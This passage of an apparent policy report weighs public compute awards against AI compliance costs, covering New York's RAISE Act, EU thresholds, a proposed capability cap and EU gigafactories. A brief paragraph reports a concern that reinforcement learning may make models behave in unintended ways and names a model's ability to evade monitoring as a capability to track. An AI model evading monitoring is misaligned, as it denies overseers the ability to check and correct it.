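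New York's rules are light for small companies, even those above the compute threshold. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires every developer above 10^26 FLOP to publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The main fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to these large companies.

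A startup that reached 10^26 FLOP on public machines would use about 70 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, worth $140 million at $2 each. Next to that, the cost of a short report is tiny. The revenue test already does most of what an offset is supposed to do, because it spares small companies the expensive duties in the first place. (Revenue includes that of affiliates, so a startup that sold itself to Google would count as large.)

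The test does not cover a rich company that has not started selling anything. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that New York lawmakers introduced a bill in late October 2026 that would close this gap. The bill, the RAISE Act 2.0, would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years. No startup that depends on public compute is near that figure. The most that Sovereign AI gives a company is a million GPU-hours, worth about $2 million.

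Most public awards are also far below the compute thresholds. A million GPU-hours provides about a seventh of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a seventieth of the American threshold of 10^26. Apertus, the largest model that academics have trained on a public machine, used two-thirds of the EU threshold. Even OpenEuroLLM's award of more than 10 million GPU-hours would probably not produce a model above the EU threshold, because the consortium has to split it among four supercomputers.

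New York's definition of a frontier developer appears to protect startups that adapt other people's models. If a startup uses a small public award to fine-tune a downloaded model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, the combined compute is above the threshold, but the definition covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model.

The EU has a lower threshold that public compute awards can exceed. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. The developer of such a model has lighter duties, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The EU's fast lane allocation of 50,000 GPU-hours stays just under the 10^23 threshold, but Britain's largest Innovator award provides twice that amount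 and EuroLLM-22B used more than five times as much. Models built purely for research are exempt and open models are excused from some of the paperwork, but a startup that sells a closed model gets neither concession.

The EU has users whom free compute could compensate, and it offers startups dedicated access to its machines. But the duties these users face consist of paperwork, so time with a copyright lawyer would help them more than time on a GPU.

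### What GPU-hours can pay for

| Tool | Burden on a small developer | What free GPU time does | What else a public facility could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | Reports, testing and security | Frees money for these if the developer would have bought the compute | Shared security staff, testers and lawyers |
| License | Permission to train or release a model | Nothing | Early tests that show what would fail |
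| Customer checks | Proof of identity and purpose, and delay | Avoids commercial clouds for the length of the award | Vetting that cloud companies could accept |
| Limits on chip supply | Higher prices and longer waits | Replaces chips the developer can't get | A reserved share for small users |

Suppose that complying with a rule costs a startup $2 million a year (an invented figure) and the government gives it a million GPU-hours. If the startup had planned to buy that compute at $2 an hour to train a model, it can spend the savings on compliance, and the award exactly offsets the cost of the rule. But the award then doesn't lead to a new model, since the startup would have trained it anyway. If the startup could never have afforded the compute, the award makes a new model possible but doesn't free up any money for compliance.

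A program therefore can't use the same GPU-hour both to offset a rule's burden and to make new work possible. British subsidy rules make offsetting that burden even harder. A small company developing a product must cover at least 55% of the project's cost, so accepting free compute can commit it to spending more of its own money.

A facility that shared specialists among its users would avoid this problem. One team of security engineers, safety testers and lawyers might cost $3 million a year, or $100,000 per startup if 30 startups shared it. Few of them could hire such a team alone. Some parts of such a facility exist or are planned, such as the testers at Britain's AI Security Institute and Cyfronet's separate storage for each user.

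The help would end when a startup moved to a commercial cloud, just as it began serving customers and its risks grew. The startup would also remain legally responsible for its model. Still, this is the best way for public programs to reduce compliance costs, because those costs are mostly fixed and sharing them lowers them for everyone.

Shared specialists would matter more if the RAISE Act 2.0 passed, because it would require state-licensed independent examiners to assess covered companies' safety practices. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need as much technical knowledge as the companies' own researchers. Such people are scarce, and the largest developers could outbid everyone else for them. A small developer below the $1 billion line would not legally need an examiner, but a hospital or bank might come to expect an examiner's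 assessment before buying its model.

### Permission, vetting and supply

Free compute does not help a developer that lacks a required license. The closest recent proposal in Washington to a licensing requirement concerns the release of models rather than their training. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators want to let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge its decisions in federal court. The power would apply to the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them.

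A startup that used public compute to catch up with these companies could spend its whole award on a model and then be blocked from releasing it. Google could survive a blocked release much more easily. Government experts could reduce the startup's risk by testing early versions on the public machine, though a good early result would not bind whoever made the final decision. The senators had not yet agreed on who would run the tests.

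The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would do the same. If either passed in that form, small developers could lose the protection of New York's and California's revenue tests, unless Congress wrote a similar one.

Customer checks create a smaller burden. A cloud company does about as much work to vet a customer who wants $50,000 of compute as one who wants $50 million, so it has a reason to turn away small or unusual customers. These customers can use a public machine instead, but public programs vet people too, often more closely. If cloud companies could rely on a public program's review, a startup would have to pass only one check. Otherwise it will face a cloud company's check when its public compute award ends.

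Of the burdens governance creates, free GPU time most directly relieves limits on chip supply, at least for those who get it. But the government buys from the same supply as everyone else. Under a fixed annual quota, each chip in a public supercomputer is one that a private buyer doesn't get, and that buyer may well be a startup that applied for public compute and was turned down.

This effect is negligible now because the three programs hold about 0.4% of the world's AI compute, but it would grow with the programs. To help small developers under a quota, a government could instead require chipmakers or cloud companies to reserve part of their supply for those developers. This would move chips from large buyers to small ones without adding another bidder to the market. Export controls don't require such a remedy because they mainly restrict buyers abroad.

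### Capping the leaders

A license requirement makes it more expensive to enter the market, while companies that already have a license keep selling. A cap on the most capable models instead stops the leaders from moving further ahead and leaves everyone below the cap free to catch up.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed such a cap on November 30, 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman proposed the cap to keep people in control of AI, but also wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration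 of power."

By a rough calculation, a public program could match the companies' best model in about three years if a cap stopped them at one that took 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP to train. That is the estimate for the largest training run of mid-2026, and all of Isambard-AI could perform about 1/150 of it in 90 days. The public machine would close this gap in three years if its capacity grew 1.8-fold a year and better methods cut the compute needed for the same model threefold a year (an assumed rate). Without a cap, the companies' largest run would be 125 times bigger by then if it grew fivefold a year.

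This assumes that the limit doesn't change, that the leaders' better methods reach everyone else, and that one project gets the whole machine. A follower that reached the limit would also have to show that its safeguards were good enough, and the companies that passed earlier would already have the staff and evidence. The cap then works like a license and favors those earlier companies unless they share their safety methods. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

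OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, the same as for a random choice among four tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining.

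*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who considers perplexity a better basis for pacing AI than compute, because much of the recent speedup in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. But a perplexity cap would stop a startup that found a way to train an excellent model on few chips, just as it would stop Google. The startup would stay below a FLOP threshold, so FLOP thresholds protect efficient newcomers in a way that direct measures of capability don't.

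Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

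Kaplan also warned that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). A cap on pretraining would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways their developers did not intend. He wants companies to also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it has an interest in how any cap works, but the comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is hard to dismiss.

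Kaplan's objection weakens the competition case for a perplexity cap. The leaders would keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, so a public program that matched their perplexity would still be behind. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (range 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies' models, and Ivanov is not certain it does, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Followers would gain ground, but much more slowly than in the calculation above.

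A limit on compute would be harder to get around in this way. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier laws assume larger pretraining runs are the path to better models. California and New York partly address this concern by counting reinforcement learning toward their 10^26 thresholds, but they don't count the compute that a finished model uses to work through a question.

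The RAISE Act 2.0 would go further and let a New York state office limit the compute that covered companies use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. Companies under such a limit would have spare chips. If they rented them out, compute prices would fall and startups would benefit, perhaps by more than they gain from public awards. If the companies used the chips to serve more customers, newcomers would face stronger competition.

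### Telling rules from costs

Most of the concentration in AI came before compute governance. Academic labs had already lost most of their share of large models when President Biden's order set the first American training-compute threshold in October 2023. Grok-3, the first model known to exceed that threshold, came out a month after President Trump rescinded the order. Some companies may have had to report their plans while the order was in force, but a reporting requirement is very unlikely to have kept anyone out of a market where one training run costs over $100 million.

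The timing is good evidence that the cost of training explains most of today's concentration. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of future rules, especially licenses, which could exclude companies regardless of how much money they had.

One way to detect an effect is to check whether developers deliberately stay just below a threshold. Tax researchers use this method to see whether firms report incomes slightly under the level at which a higher rate begins. If the rules deterred developers, unusually many models would use about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, say, and few would use just over 10^26. But Epoch AI expects only a few dozen models above 10^26 FLOP, and its estimates of training compute are rough enough to hide such a cluster.

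Comparing places is also difficult because New York's law covers any frontier model that its developer offers in the state, even if the developer is based in Texas and trains the model there. Researchers could instead record which models companies withhold from New York or the EU, and whether smaller developers do so more often. Even then, a company might blame regulation when the real reason was a lack of local staff or customers.

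An experiment could separate the two causes more cleanly. Britain's cloud trial allowed officials to choose among good applicants by ballot. A larger version could randomly assign startups to receive GPU-hours, legal and security help of equal value, both, or neither. The GPU-hours would do more to help startups release models and win customers if compute costs were the main obstacle, and the compliance help would do more if rules were. Receiving both might also help more than the sum of the two separate effects, which would mean that startups faced both obstacles at once.

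Few startups today are close enough to a frontier threshold for a trial of compliance help. The trial would work better with rules that already affect them, such as the EU's duties for general-purpose models or the approval of medical software. That would test whether the help is useful to young AI companies, but not what a frontier license would do.

### Making access conditional on safety

Some governments already treat public compute and safety rules as parts of one policy. California's *SB 53* imposes duties on frontier developers and creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cluster for "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI. The duties took effect in January 2026, while StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that the consortium was still preparing an assessment of the state's computing resources in December.

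A program could link public compute more closely to governance by making access depend on safety practices. Before a large award, a startup might have to agree to outside testing, secure storage for its model and prompt reporting of serious incidents. These conditions would cover developers far below any legal threshold, without a new law. The operator controls the machine, so it could check some conditions itself, and it could also provide the testing and storage. Startups would also have working safety practices by the time they grew large enough for the law to require them.

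New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, exempts Empire AI, the state's public computing consortium, and academic research at the state's universities. The exemption makes sense for small research projects, but it would be harder to defend if the consortium or a university trained a frontier model.

Conditions on using public compute can also add to the burden it is supposed to offset. A startup with rich investors could avoid the conditions by renting the same number of chips privately, while a poorer rival on a public machine would have to comply. The conditions would then apply to the small developers with the least money and to none of the leading companies. To prevent this, a program could scale its requirements to the size and risk of each project and pay for the testing it requires.

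The more serious objection is that officials would gain power over who builds AI. They could refuse compute to a company whose products they disliked, or to researchers who criticised government uses of AI. Vague conditions, such as the EU's requirement of "trustworthy and ethical" AI, make this easier because they leave reviewers far more discretion than a rule about securing a model against theft. Under the Senate draft, a company could go to court over a blocked release, but an applicant has no right to an award of public compute.

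The British government gave Doubleword free compute and became its customer. The government also obtained rights to invest in several of the companies it supports. A startup that relies on the government for compute, revenue and possibly investment might hesitate to oppose its policies, even if no official ever threatened the company.

Clear rules would reduce this power. A program could publish a short list of safety conditions, let an independent body hear appeals, and choose by lottery among everyone who met the conditions. The lottery would prevent officials from picking favorites, but it would also rule out Britain's stated approach of concentrating compute on the most promising teams.

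For now, a rejected applicant can still rent chips from a commercial cloud, so the state's power over AI developers is limited. That would change if a public machine became the only affordable way to train a leading model, or if the government also decided who could rent chips elsewhere.

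## Whether governments could provide compute at frontier scale

If today's public machines are too small to match the frontier, governments could build bigger ones. The EU has invited companies to bid for up to seven "gigafactories", and the US Energy Department plans a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States or the EU could afford a much larger machine than any of these. A site with a million H100-equivalents would cost roughly $45 billion to build and $8 billion a year to maintain. A government would still have to choose between using a machine that size for one very large project and dividing it among many small ones.

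### What the EU wants to build

EuroHPC JU opened the bidding on July 30, 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) describe four medium sites and three large ones, each built in two phases:

| Per site | Medium (four sites) | Large (three sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum H100-equivalents, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing, second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW |
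| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

In its first phase, a medium gigafactory could be roughly the size of JUPITER, a machine the EU already has, which the tender puts at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. If all seven sites met only the minimum, they would start with 220,000 H100-equivalents in total and grow to 600,000, about two-fifths of what Colossus 2 has today. Bidders may build more, but the EU won't pay extra for it.

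The EU's tender for seven AI gigafactories requires at least 100,000 H100-equivalents only of the three large sites, and only in the second phase. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that each site would house at least 100,000 advanced chips, which was the Commission's plan in 2025. Because the tender counts in H100-equivalents, a large site could open with 16,000 new chips if each equals 2.5 H100s. A large site could also be spread over several places, as long as one of them eventually has 75,000 H100-equivalents.

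A developer with sole use of 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. xAI used more than that to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The gigafactories probably won't reach full size before 2029, because the second phase needs money from the EU budget that starts in 2028.

### The money and the bids

The EU and its member countries hope to invest up to €10 billion in AI gigafactories and attract at least €20 billion from private investors, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. That roughly fits the tender's estimate of at least €4–5 billion per site. But the EU had committed only €1 billion at launch, all for the first phase. Member countries must at least match that, which would bring firm public funding to at least €2 billion.

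Public authorities will spend all of this money on computing time over five years, starting when a site opens, so the companies must first raise the money to build it. The EU also limits its share to 17% of what a site spends on computing hardware. To receive the full €1 billion, a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on hardware, more than the low-end estimate for an entire site.

Public guarantees can still make a loan much easier to get, because banks lend more readily to a data center with a reliable customer, and few customers are more reliable than a group of governments. But the guarantee for the second phase depends on the next EU budget, which governments have not yet agreed on.

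The timetable has slipped several times. The Commission had hoped to open the call by the end of 2025, but opened it later, with bids due on November 12, 2026. On October 22, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids and was extending the deadline to December 3. The absence of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies often submit large tenders at the last moment.

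On November 5, EuroHPC JU then moved the deadline for medium sites to February 4, 2027, but kept the December 3 deadline for large sites. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that the extension was meant to let countries finish their budget procedures and commit their money. Under the rules quoted in a list of answers from EuroHPC JU, countries should have made those commitments before the call opened.

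Spain's bid shows how late some of the preparation was. Telefónica, the builder ACS and the bank Santander will together hold 47% of the company behind it, according to Revista Ejecutivos' *Telefónica, ACS y Santander controlarán el 47 % de la gigafactoría* (2026). Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the bid in September as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026) reported that Catalonia's government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square meters of land for the site only in mid-November, about two weeks before the deadline.

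Portugal has planned a site at the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of national money for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). The German state of Bavaria has led a bid called Blue Swan, with no industrial company in charge, according to notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood.

The Nordic-Baltic bid is more commercial. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the energy-storage company Skeleton, and the cloud companies Nscale and Verda plan to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Agence Europe lists all four countries under the medium sites, which would give the group until February to bid. EuroHPC JU expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and they will have up to 18 months after signing to start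 operating.

### Who would use the gigafactories?

A gigafactory with idle chips loses money, so its owners need customers who can use tens of thousands of chips. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker 2025), a study for Interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, argued that only leading AI labs have that much demand. By October 2025, developers had trained 36 models using more than 10^25 FLOP. Five labs had trained 25 of these models, and the only European developer to have trained any was Mistral, with two.

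Data centers usually rely on an anchor customer, a company that reserves most of the site before it opens. Sieker thought a gigafactory was unlikely to find one in Europe. Mistral's decisions since then support this view. It has bought its own chips and begun selling computing capacity, so it may compete with the gigafactories rather than rent from them.

Sieker's alternative was for a gigafactory to serve many smaller customers and offer them training, ready-made software and engineers as well as chips. It would then compete with "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI chips and often charge less than the hyperscalers. Several neoclouds are European, so a gigafactory could not win customers just by being European. Nscale, one of these European neoclouds, has now joined the Nordic-Baltic bid, so if that bid succeeds, the gigafactory may be much like an ordinary neocloud with a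 government contract.

The Commission argues that Europe needs the capacity and that governments can be the first customers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to Quartz (2026). EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes public authorities as the anchor customer, whose orders are supposed to make private investment less risky. The tender also calls for evidence from bidders of other customers, such as letters of intent or signed contracts, which is close to what Sieker had recommended.

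Some of those customers may be the companies Europe wants to depend on less. The tender allows hyperscalers to be anchor customers and may exempt the services they run at a gigafactory from its rules on European control. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), from the digital policy think tank Open Future, argues that the companies with enough demand to make the sites profitable will probably include those that already dominate Europe's cloud market. It cites the Commission's finding that European data centers often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment faster.

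European AI companies had raised the issue before the call opened. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 of these companies, supported the gigafactories as a way to avoid relying solely on foreign providers.

The tender's safeguards protect European control of the sites better than they protect newcomers' access to the chips. A company under European control must lead each project, a public body will oversee it, and the operator must screen all users, including a hyperscaler's customers. Bidders that start with a few large customers must explain how and when they will bring in more European ones. If Microsoft reserved half of a gigafactory, public orders would have helped to finance capacity for Microsoft. It might have rented the same number of chips elsewhere, so its lead would not necessarily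 grow, but startups would gain little from that half of the site.

The most useful measure would be the share of chip time that European startups and researchers use, say three years after opening. A high share would address much of Open Future's criticism.

### The Energy Department's machines

The United States is planning very large public machines for scientific research. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, directing the Energy Department to build a computing platform for AI-assisted science. A month earlier, the department had announced two systems with Nvidia and Oracle for Argonne National Laboratory. Equinox was to have 10,000 Blackwell chips and open in the first half of 2026. Solstice was to have 100,000, but the announcement did not include an opening date.

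If each of Solstice's 100,000 chips equals 2.5 H100s, it would have 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than all seven gigafactories must have in their first phase and 46 times as many as Isambard-AI, but about a sixth as many as Colossus 2. Nvidia advertises 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and its companion machine, Equinox, together, but they would reach about 270 in the 16-bit format.

Who may use Solstice matters as much as its size. On the department's existing supercomputers, researchers from universities and companies can apply for free time if they publish their results. Companies that want to keep their results private usually pay the full cost. If Solstice follows these rules, a startup could get free time for research it publishes but no subsidy for a commercial model it keeps private.

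Solstice may not follow them, because the department wants companies to both invest in the machine and use it. Reuters reported in October 2025 that under a similar agreement with AMD for machines at Oak Ridge, companies provide equipment and capital and both sides share the computing. The executive order also calls for strict vetting of outside users. This makes sense for a platform that will hold sensitive government data, but it could keep out small developers.

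The leading AI companies are already partners in the Genesis Mission. In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The companies' models can help scientists, and the companies may learn which scientific problems those models handle badly. Solstice could be excellent for physics and medicine without challenging these companies.

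The department could widen access without building another machine by reserving part of Solstice for academics. A tenth of it would be 25,000 H100-equivalents, about 14 times what the NAIRR pilot had on its federally funded machines in January 2026. That share would give American academics about as much compute as JUPITER has, but it would not produce a new frontier company.

### The price of a million H100-equivalents

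The gigafactory tender gives a rough price for a larger site. It estimates that the companies building a gigafactory will have to invest at least €4–5 billion. For 120–150 megawatts of computing, that is about €33 billion per gigawatt, or $38 billion at the exchange rate in ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

If its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a site of a million H100-equivalents would need about 850 megawatts for computing. The estimate then depends on the price used:

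- At the tender's price per gigawatt, the site would cost about $32 billion.
- Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a price of $50–60 billion per gigawatt in August 2025. That gives $43–51 billion.
- At €5 billion for every 100,000 H100-equivalents, it would cost about $57 billion.

A middle figure of $45 billion is reasonable, though the true cost could easily be $10 billion higher or lower. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The public site would therefore cost about as much as these four companies spend in three weeks, though their spending also covers other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

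Governments usually find it easier to announce a building than to fund it year after year. The table spreads construction costs over the life of the equipment and adds the cost of electricity and staff. The lifetimes, prices and salaries are assumptions.

| Cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | $30 billion, replaced every five years | $6.0 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | $15 billion over 15 years | $1.0 billion |
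| Electricity | 1,000 MW without a break, at $80 per megawatt-hour | $0.7 billion |
| Staff | 1,000 people at $250,000 each | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | About $8 billion |

Congress gave the National Science Foundation about $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026. A single site would cost nearly that much each year, or about 265 times what the NAIRR pilot received.

Chips account for most of the cost. Replacing them every three years instead of five would raise the total to about $12 billion a year. Electricity is relatively cheap but can be hard to obtain, since a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor and a new grid connection can take years. The staff budget would pay for engineers to run the site but could hire few leading AI researchers, who can earn many times the assumed salary at a private lab.

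Spending $8 billion a year would not keep the site at the frontier either. Epoch AI expects a site in Iowa to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027. A government that ordered a million in 2027 would probably open its site in 2028 or 2029, at less than a third of that size. To keep up, the government would have to expand the site as well as replace its chips, so its budget would need to grow for as long as private sites did.

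Governments could afford to build a very large, frontier-scale site, but to keep up with companies they would have to spend more every year, and public budgets rarely grow that way.

### One training run or hundreds of users

If a government did build the site, its million H100-equivalents, running at 40% utilisation, would take about 73 days to match the largest training run of mid-2026, which used an estimated 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The same 1.75 billion or so GPU-hours could instead cover more than 11,000 of the largest awards on Britain's Innovator route.

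The frontier project would also need far more than 73 days. If final training took only 18% of its total compute, as it did for the Olmo 3 models, the team would need the whole site for about 13 months. It would need more chips after that to serve the finished model to customers.

The operator of a very large site could reserve 5% of it for small users without slowing the frontier project much. Those users would share about nine times the capacity of Isambard-AI, which would help researchers who test models or train small ones. But a second team that wanted to build a frontier model would have to wait a year for its turn. Splitting the site between two such teams would double the time each needed, and both might finish with outdated models.

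The choice is harder for the gigafactories because governments will buy only part of each site's capacity. In the first phase of a large gigafactory, the EU and member countries would pay at least €400 million over five years, or about $91 million a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, that buys about 46 million GPU-hours a year, which is 13% of the site's minimum capacity and about as much as all of Isambard-AI could supply in a year.

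The authorities could use their hours for a whole year on one project by taking over all 40,000 H100-equivalents for about 47 days. The project could then perform about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly three times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, but public researchers would have no time left that year. The operator would also have to interrupt its paying customers' work. Under the tender, it would provide a single block of computing for exceptionally heavy jobs only on a "best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement.

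The actual amount would be smaller still, because the initial contracts reserve about 40% of public time at large sites for ready-made AI services, meant mainly for public administrations and small companies. These services may help a hospital or a town council more than a share of a training run would. Reserving time for them also shows that the EU does not intend to use its whole allocation on one challenger to OpenAI.

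### A shared public laboratory

Some researchers want governments to put their best people and chips into one project. They often call it a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries have run together since 1954. No single university could afford CERN's particle accelerators, and supporters argue that large AI models are also becoming too expensive for one.

In 2023, the German nonprofit LAION, which publishes open data and models for AI research, called for an international facility with 100,000 advanced AI chips. Researchers would use it to build open models and study their safety. That many chips would have put the facility near the frontier at the time. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published a more detailed plan in January 2025 and put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. That is close to the total investment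 the EU now hopes to spread over seven gigafactories.

Concentrating the money at one site would solve several of the gigafactories' problems. The laboratory would be its own anchor customer, so it would not need a hyperscaler to fill the building, and it could train one model on all its chips. But the EU would have to choose one country to host it. Eighteen countries have signed the gigafactory purchasing agreement, and a plan with seven sites gives many more of them a benefit to show voters.

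The main objection is that a single public developer is another form of concentration. Its directors would decide what the model may do, who may use it and which research ideas get chips. Member governments might also want to use it for surveillance or weapons. If the laboratory made a poor technical choice, all the money would be committed to it, whereas five competing companies can each try a different approach.

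Critics fear that a shared AI laboratory would hold too much power, and adopting CERN's rules would partly address this. Each member country has one vote on CERN's council, so no government controls it alone, and CERN publishes its results. But sharing is easier in particle physics, because its discoveries rarely have an immediate commercial or military use, while a frontier AI model may have both. If the AI laboratory released its model for anyone to download, startups could build on it and private companies would lose some of their power, but criminals could use it too. If the laboratory kept the model secure, it would have to decide whom to trust with access, which would give it much of the power that critics fear.

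The effect on concentration also depends on whether other developers may compete with the public laboratory. A public laboratory that joined today's leading developers would add one more source of advanced models, and a customer unhappy with its terms could go elsewhere. By contrast, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023, under which governments would ban everyone except a single international laboratory from developing the most advanced AI.

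MAGIC's proponents defend its monopoly on safety grounds, since a laboratory without rivals would have no reason to rush. This argument is serious if competition is the main danger. But the monopoly would also remove the check that makes an ordinary public competitor fairly safe to create, which is that developers and customers who disagree with it can go elsewhere. Member governments could limit the laboratory's power by voting on major decisions, letting outside experts inspect its work and guaranteeing smaller countries access. All these protections would work only if governments kept respecting them after the laboratory had built something very valuable.
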